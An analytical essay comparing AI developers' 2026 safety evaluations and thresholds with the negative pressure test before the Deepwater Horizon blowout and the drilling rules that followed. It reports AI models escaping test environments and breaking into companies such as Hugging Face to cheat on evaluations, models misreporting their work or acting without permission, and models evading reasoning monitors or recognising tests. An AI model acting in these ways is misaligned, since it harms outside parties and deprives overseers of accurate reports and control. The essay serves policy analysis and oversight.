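OpenAI had particular reason for care that month because in July its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI afterwards paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, and held back larger runs until 28 August. Its rival Anthropic read the summer's evidence differently. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

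Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September was a more expensive decision. The model was days or weeks from launch and better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it would go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The news broke a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

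This result was easier to interpret than Astra's hacking ability because OpenAI had just published figures for the predecessor. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claimed that, on a new suite of tests, the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Whatever those tests miss, a lower score from the next model on the same measures is clearly a step backwards, and a threshold for dangerous ability doesn't allow that comparison.

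OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

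OpenAI withheld one model partly because it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra, then seven weeks later released another with a fault of the same general kind. The decisions may well be consistent, because the second fault may be much smaller and OpenAI had added safeguards. But outsiders need to know how large a decline OpenAI will tolerate, and a statement that GPT-6.1 Astra was not as good as the company wanted does not give them that information.

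### Warnings that went unread

Before the July breach, METR's post of 26 June described GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting its test environment. It also reported that OpenAI's own incidents included a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. Less than three weeks later, Hugging Face detected an intruder. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach, along with an unnamed model that OpenAI has since deactivated. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* recounts that the models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

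Both OpenAI and METR had noticed that the model cheated. METR treated this mainly as a measurement problem and as evidence that OpenAI's monitoring worked. The cheating could also have been read as a sign that a model which attacks its own test should have no route to the internet while taking one. OpenAI strengthened its isolation and network controls after the breach. METR could not fairly have been expected to foresee an attack on another company, since its examples took place inside the test, but the breach does count against its reassurance about monitoring. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the breach a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

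On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Staff had discovered this by reviewing the company's records of 141,000 evaluation runs. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, so some of the records may have gone unexamined for more than three months.

Six days before that announcement, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had repeated the company's judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with tighter safeguards, and Mythos 5 was among the models that had broken in. The UK AI Security Institute also counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and plant malicious code in an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights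 AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that most came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In mid-August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The old rating may have been defensible, because it concerned catastrophic outcomes and the break-ins happened in badly configured tests. However, Anthropic gave the rating without knowing what its models had done in those tests. The August report also disclosed that a gap in one of the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

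Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this about four months later, on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. The delay is weak evidence of when staff first understood what had happened, so they may not have misread the results. Meta reported a break-in by its Muse model on 5 August and blamed a configuration error by Irregular, a firm that was running the test.

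### Anthropic's judgement calls from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research. For months the argument was over whether progress had doubled.

In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic accepted that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the work was moving twice as fast.

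The Claude Opus 5.5 system card followed in September, with an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That lower bound does not rule out a true figure of 2 or more. Anthropic did not declare the threshold met until November.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Estimate or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | August | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
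| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | September | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Before METR's report | About 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment | 5 November | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | November | 1.88 times (interval 1.62 to 2.28), judged not to be 2 |
| Anthropic's share prospectus | The day after Mythos 5.2 | Threshold met, because of expected progress |

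These numbers measure slightly different things. METR measured how fast the scores of Anthropic's models were rising on a combined index of benchmarks, compared with before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models. The baseline also matters, and METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster.

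METR's figures partly support Anthropic's claim, in the Mythos 5.2 card, that internal use of the model did not double the company's overall research progress. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that basis, an increase of 0.9 over the old rate would include 0.72 from AI, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. But the same calculation at the top of METR's interval gives a speed-up of more than 2.4 times, and METR stressed that the 80% figure was very uncertain.

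Mowshowitz thought the judgement in the Mythos card indefensible. He pointed out that 32 of 100 refits of the data had produced a figure of 2 or more. A one-in-three chance of reaching 2 is a poor basis for saying confidently that a model is below it, or for saying that it is above. He thought it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to stay below 2, since the early version that METR received for testing was stronger at AI research than the released one. That difference is the only evidence he gives, and it could have an ordinary explanation.

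The wording of the policy settled the matter, because it applies where Anthropic observes "or expects" enough acceleration. In the prospectus, the company wrote that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR had already agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

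The judgement on biological weapons was less contested but just as hard to check. The Mythos 5.2 card reports on teams of experts who used the model in research exercises. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 in one exercise and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model was still below its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody had said which number would have put it above.

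On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed its next training run by six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the decision proactive and said no particular safety risk had prompted it. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how the company reads its test results.

### What developers' own accounts can establish

Nearly all of this comes from the companies or from people who worked on terms the companies set. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and computing credits, according to its *Featured Research*. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on private information, and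 METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Anthropic gave METR more access but also redacted more of the resulting report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

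A company's admissions against its own interest deserve more trust than its reassurances. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by telling the Wall Street Journal that a nearly finished model was dishonest. The Critical label on GPT-6 Astra is less clear-cut, because saying a model is too good at hacking for general release also signals that it is very capable, and OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares.

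The bigger difficulty is that only some decisions become public. A company that cancels a launch has to explain itself to customers and investors, but if its managers accept a doubtful result and nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never hear of it. In late November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release safely. The sources described models that concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations in safety tests. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost, and OpenAI said it had adopted requirements that could slow releases. Because the sources were anonymous, their account is hard to compare with any particular system card.

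The 2026 cases therefore show that developers do sometimes act on an unclear warning and have missed some serious ones, but not how often either happens. Outsiders did much to bring the missed ones to light. Hugging Face found the intruder in its own systems, and Google's disclosure followed a reporter's questions.

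## Pass and fail rules in drilling and in AI, and how far the comparison holds

In April 2010 no US regulation required a negative pressure test, so the men in the drill shack had no official limit to compare with the 1,400 psi on the gauge. Today an offshore operator must get the regulator's approval for its pass criteria before the test begins. AI developers have also begun to set thresholds before they test, though they mostly choose those thresholds themselves.

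### What the rig lacked

BP required negative tests under certain conditions but left the method to each well's team, and one employee admitted that the tests "could be different on every single rig". The crew of the Marianas, another Transocean rig, had run the previous negative test at Macondo differently. On 20 April both Robert Kaluza, the day-shift well site leader, and Brian Morel, the engineer who sent out the plan, asked a mud engineer how the Horizon's crew usually ran the test. Fred Bartlit's team at the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the industry as a whole had no standard method either. An independent expert told the team that he had needed an academic text to find a procedure.

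The team then listed what a written procedure should contain:

- how deep the crew will replace the mud
- the volumes of fluid to pump
- the pressures and returning volumes to expect
- the criteria for a pass and a fail
- instructions for diagnosing and dealing with odd readings

The Deepwater Horizon's crew had the depth and the volumes, although the volumes were calculated for a more efficient pump than the rig had. Nobody had written down the other three items, which the crew needed at six o'clock, when the pressure came back for the third time.

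### The American rules since 2010

On 14 October 2010 the regulator issued an emergency rule that required a negative pressure test on every offshore well in federal waters. The rule drew 38 comments, 21 of them from the oil industry. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over offshore safety in 2011, issued a permanent version, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012). It required the test only on wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed and wells whose casing hangs from the seabed. Both kinds lose the weight of the mud above the seabed when the rig leaves.

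Some of the changes directly addressed problems at Macondo. Operators now had to install a mechanical barrier in the final casing in addition to cement, and BSEE specified that float valves did not count as mechanical barriers. At Macondo the float collar had been the only mechanical obstacle inside the casing, and the court found that it had never closed. The emergency rule had required two mechanical barriers, so the permanent rule was weaker in that respect.

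BSEE also adopted the American Petroleum Institute's cementing standard, as revised after the blowout. The standard defines the tests that cement must pass before it counts as a barrier. Operators have to explain in their permit applications how they used the standard, but they don't have to submit an evaluation of the finished cement job.

Commenters objected that the test can do damage. In several deep wells, they said, lowering the pressure as far as seawater would lower it had crushed the casing. BSEE decided that the test should lower the pressure only to the level expected after the crew disconnects the blowout preventer.

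Another commenter objected to requiring independent engineers to check whether the preventer could cut the drill pipe, saying that prudent companies already did this calculation. BSEE replied that the rule ensured that everyone would do it, "not just prudent operators". BSEE's other checks are less independent. A registered engineer must certify the casing and cement design, but may work for the operator.

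In 2016 BSEE gathered its rules on well control into one part of the regulations, which now includes the negative test. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026), BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers by the time it relaxed the rules in May 2019, and environmental groups sued a month later. In 2023 the agency tightened the rules again, saying that the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions", but operators could still go 21 days between inspections of the blowout preventer, up from 14 before 2019 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

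In February 2026 BSEE proposed relaxing its rules again. Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer component, and would have to submit the qualifications of their independent checkers only if asked. The notice (Federal Register, 2026) estimates that the changes would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years, less than the cost of hiring the Deepwater Horizon for one day.

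None of this has changed the negative test rule. The government's online edition of the regulations, eCFR's *Well Operations and Equipment*, shows no amendment to that section between 2016 and July 2026. The agency that enforces it has changed, though. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that the administration had recombined the two bureaus that regulators split after the disaster, and that Democrats and environmentalists saw this as undoing a key reform. The merged agency, the Marine Minerals Administration, has since proposed easing the rules for Arctic drilling, according to *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* (Schuler, 2026).

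### What today's rule would have changed at Macondo

| What Bartlit's team wanted | On the Horizon, 20 April 2010 | US rules in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 8,367 feet | Written steps for replacing the mud, which the regulator approves |
| Volumes to pump | Listed, but too low | Procedures for tracking fluid going in and coming out |
| Expected pressures and returns | None | Not named |
| Pass and fail criteria | None | The operator writes them and the regulator approves them |
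| Steps for odd readings | None | Investigate at once; if the test failed, fix the fault, notify the regulator and get approval for the retest |

The rule lists "pressure buildup or observed flow" as examples of a failed test, which would have ruled out judging the test by flow alone, as Kaluza, Vidrine and Morel did. Any later change to the criteria also needs approval, so the men could not have switched to a more convenient standard that evening.

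Even under this rule, someone who believed in the bladder effect could have accepted the test. The operator investigates its own odd reading and must tell the regulator only if the investigation "confirms" a failure. The six men did a rough investigation for 80 minutes and wrongly concluded that the well was fine. The rule would have been stronger if it had required the operator to report the reading before explaining it.

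The rule's best protection is a separate requirement that the operator have two barriers in place before the negative test, with the second just above the shoe track. At Macondo that would have meant a plug on top of the suspect cement before anyone removed the mud, and misreading the test might then have done no harm.

But a plug above the shoe track shields the cement below it, so the test shows whether the plug holds and gives much less information about the cement. Morel's draft of 14 April had the same drawback. The regulators have in effect accepted a less informative test to make a wrong answer less dangerous, which seems right when the people reading the test are fallible.

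The rule has no category for an inconclusive test, but Norway's well integrity standard, NORSOK D-010, does. Its 2013 revision calls for a written plan for a leak or an inconclusive result, along with a diagram of the test lines and valve positions. A diagram might have led someone to trace the kill line and ask why its pressure differed from the drill pipe's.

### Whether the rules work

The evidence is thin. The National Academies' *Measurement and Management of Systemic Risk in Gulf of Mexico* (2023), which judges the industry as a whole, describes real improvement since 2010 in standards, equipment and the regulator's focus on safety, but calls progress uneven and finds critical gaps.

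Data on individual tests would be more useful, but the reporting system is poorly suited to producing them. Companies do report equipment failures. Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing* lists 1,129 failed blowout preventer components for 2017, from 45 of the 59 rigs in the Gulf. For negative tests, the operator documents the successful one in its final report on the well and notifies the regulator of confirmed failures. A crew that misreads a failed test will report it as a success, and the mistake will go unnoticed unless the well then blows out.

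The requirement to set criteria beforehand rests on reasoning from one accident and on common sense about how people talk themselves into conclusions. I would be surprised if it did harm, but nobody has measured how much it helps.

Courts add another incentive. In its summary of the ruling, the law firm BakerHostetler pointed out that the finding of gross negligence concerned a test that no regulation required, and that the finding raised the maximum penalty from $1,100 to $4,400 a barrel. The firm advised companies that get an unexpected test result to rerun the test or find out why before going on. It also noted that BP's own interview notes had supplied some of the most damaging evidence, which could encourage companies to write less down.

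### What AI developers have fixed in advance

Most developers' safety policies follow a pattern that Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The company sets a pass/fail rule beforehand, under which it will delay a model that can do a certain dangerous thing unless certain protections are in place.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. The new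 version relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. It keeps thresholds, such as the one for AI that doubles the pace of research, but crossing one now leads to more precautions and explanation, and to a pause only under certain conditions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each dangerous ability. At "High", OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. At "Critical", it needs them while the model is still in development. An internal group of safety staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The framework also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its models broke into Hugging Face.

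Both AI companies have written an exception for competition into their rules, and each decides for itself when it applies. A drilling company that wants to depart from the rules has to apply to an official. The 1,700 waivers suggest that officials can be generous, but BP could not have exempted itself by arguing that Shell was cutting corners.

Two laws make some of this compulsory:

| Measure | Who sets the threshold | What crossing it requires | Outside check |
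|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic | Stronger precautions; a pause depends partly on its lead over rivals | Outside reviews, such as METR's |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | OpenAI | Safeguards before release, or during development at the top level | None with a power of decision |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer, which must publish it | Whatever the developer's published framework requires | The developer must disclose any use of outside assessors |
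| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The developer, which must justify it | No release while the risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow the developer's own framework. The fine discourages a company from ignoring its threshold, but does not stop it from setting one that is vague or too high. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

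Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply with a binding law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, the only figure of its kind in these measures.

None of the four gives an outsider the power to approve the pass mark before testing begins. That power is the core of the American drilling rule.

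In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedure, but someone still has to write a sound procedure.

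### The case that the lesson carries over

The comparison between the Macondo test and AI evaluations is this reference's own. The people named below wrote about AI or about safety in other industries, not about the 1,400 psi reading.

The most obvious similarity is that both tests come late. BP ran the negative test as the last hurdle before the rig left, and developers run many of their evaluations on a nearly finished model with a launch in view. Failure is most expensive at that point, and people are most ready to accept a harmless explanation. The Macondo evidence doesn't show that the men hurried, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that AI testers must be misreading results to meet a date. The evidence better supports the view that late planning did harm, because it left the men without criteria for judging the test. A developer that sets its criteria after seeing the scores has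 a worse form of the same problem, since it can choose criteria to fit the scores.

The organisation being tested also decides whether it has passed. At Macondo the well site leader worked for BP, and Mark Hafle in Houston could only advise him. Outside testers of AI models can also only advise. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic over a threshold, but it could not change the decision. Embedded evaluators will see more than Hafle did, but they will still only be advisers unless the company gives them a say in the result.

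A negative test is supposed to put the burden of proof on the crew, who must show that the well is sealed. By the end of the evening, the men were asking whether anyone could show that it leaked. Anthropic's judgement that research had not doubled in speed with Mythos 5.2 somewhat resembles this reversal, since about a third of the refits had put the speedup at a factor of 2 or more.

The signal detection rule applied earlier to the kill line works here too. If p is the chance that the model has crossed it, a company should act as though it has whenever

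(cost of missing a real crossing) ÷ (cost of a false alarm) > (1 − p) ÷ p

If we take the refits as a rough probability, p is 0.32 and the right-hand side is about 2.1. A company that thinks a missed crossing would be even three times as bad as a false alarm should therefore declare the threshold met. Anthropic might dispute the probability or the costs, but a result "below 2" doesn't by itself settle whether to declare the threshold met. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra correctly put the burden of proof on showing that the ability was absent.

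Other industries use safety cases for this. A company must argue in writing that its operation is acceptably safe before it may start. Britain made offshore operators write them after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people. One recommendation after Macondo, reprinted in the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), was that the US Interior Department adopt something similar. Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen proposed safety cases for AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), and OpenAI made its own proposal on them in September 2026.

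I am less convinced by safety cases than by pass marks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The men on the Horizon made the same assumption about the cement. Four months before the Horizon blowout, the crew of the Sedco 711 nearly had the same accident in British waters, where safety cases were compulsory.

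### The case that it does not

Drillers agree on how to tell whether a well is sealed. Experts for opposing sides told the court that 1,400 psi on the drill pipe meant the test had failed, and the physics behind that judgment is simple. AI evaluators have no comparable standard. METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Apollo Research argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024) that evaluation methods were not yet rigorous enough for the decisions based on them. On this view, a strict pass mark for AI would give false precision, and a developer might reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence.

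This is a good objection to copying the number but a weaker one to copying the procedure, because BSEE doesn't prescribe a number for the negative test either. The operator proposes criteria for its particular well and has to follow them. A developer could likewise state before the test how it will count cheating, what range of results it will treat as inconclusive, and what it will do if the result falls in that range. The difficulty would be finding officials able to judge the proposal. The regulator's approval of BP's deep cement plug in under 90 minutes is a warning about relying on people who are short of time or expertise.

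The deeper difference is that an AI model can often recognise a test, which a well cannot do. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, the best model picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a good deal since.

This undermines the best remedy available on the rig, which was to flush out the spacer and run the test again. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a badly behaved model passes a safety test 10% of the time when it believes the situation is real, and always passes when it spots the test. If it spots half of all tests at random, its chance of passing three in a row is 0.55³, or about 17%, and more tests would soon expose it. But suppose there is a 50% chance that it can spot every test of this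 design. Its chance of passing three in a row is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.5005

and a hundred more tests would not bring that below 50%. Repetition helps only if the tests differ in ways that matter to the model. The false zero on the kill line was a little like this, since the men watched a blocked pipe for thirty minutes and learned nothing from the last twenty-nine.

Another difference is that an AI developer can release a model in stages. Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual deployment lets a company learn from experience and correct its mistakes. A developer can offer a model to a few customers, watch how it behaves, and withdraw it, whereas BP could not undo the spill. This is an advantage when the company runs the model on its own computers, but not once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can keep a copy. Staged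 release also does not prevent harm before release, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

Like a staged AI release, BP's procedure had a stage that could be reversed, since the crew could have pumped the mud back during the test or closed the blowout preventer soon afterwards. They didn't because they believed the well had passed. A staged release protects people only if somebody has decided what sign of trouble will end a stage.

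Competition makes stopping harder for an AI developer than it was for the rig. Macondo's oil would have been there the next day, and no rival could have drilled it first. An AI developer that stops may lose customers to one that does not, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. Repeating the test on the rig would have cost so little for the protection it offered that any sensible rule would have required it. Repeating an evaluation properly could delay a launch by weeks, so the case for always doing it depends on the size of the possible harm, which is much harder to estimate than the price of a well.

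AI developers can point to times when they have stopped. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed a training run, in an industry where almost no law could make them. This counts for something, and BP made no decision as expensive at Macondo. But BP did stop drilling on 9 April, short of its target depth, when going deeper had become too risky, and eleven days later its managers still accepted the negative pressure test. Everybody on the team recognised the danger on 9 April, but on 20 April they had an explanation that made the warning signs seem harmless.
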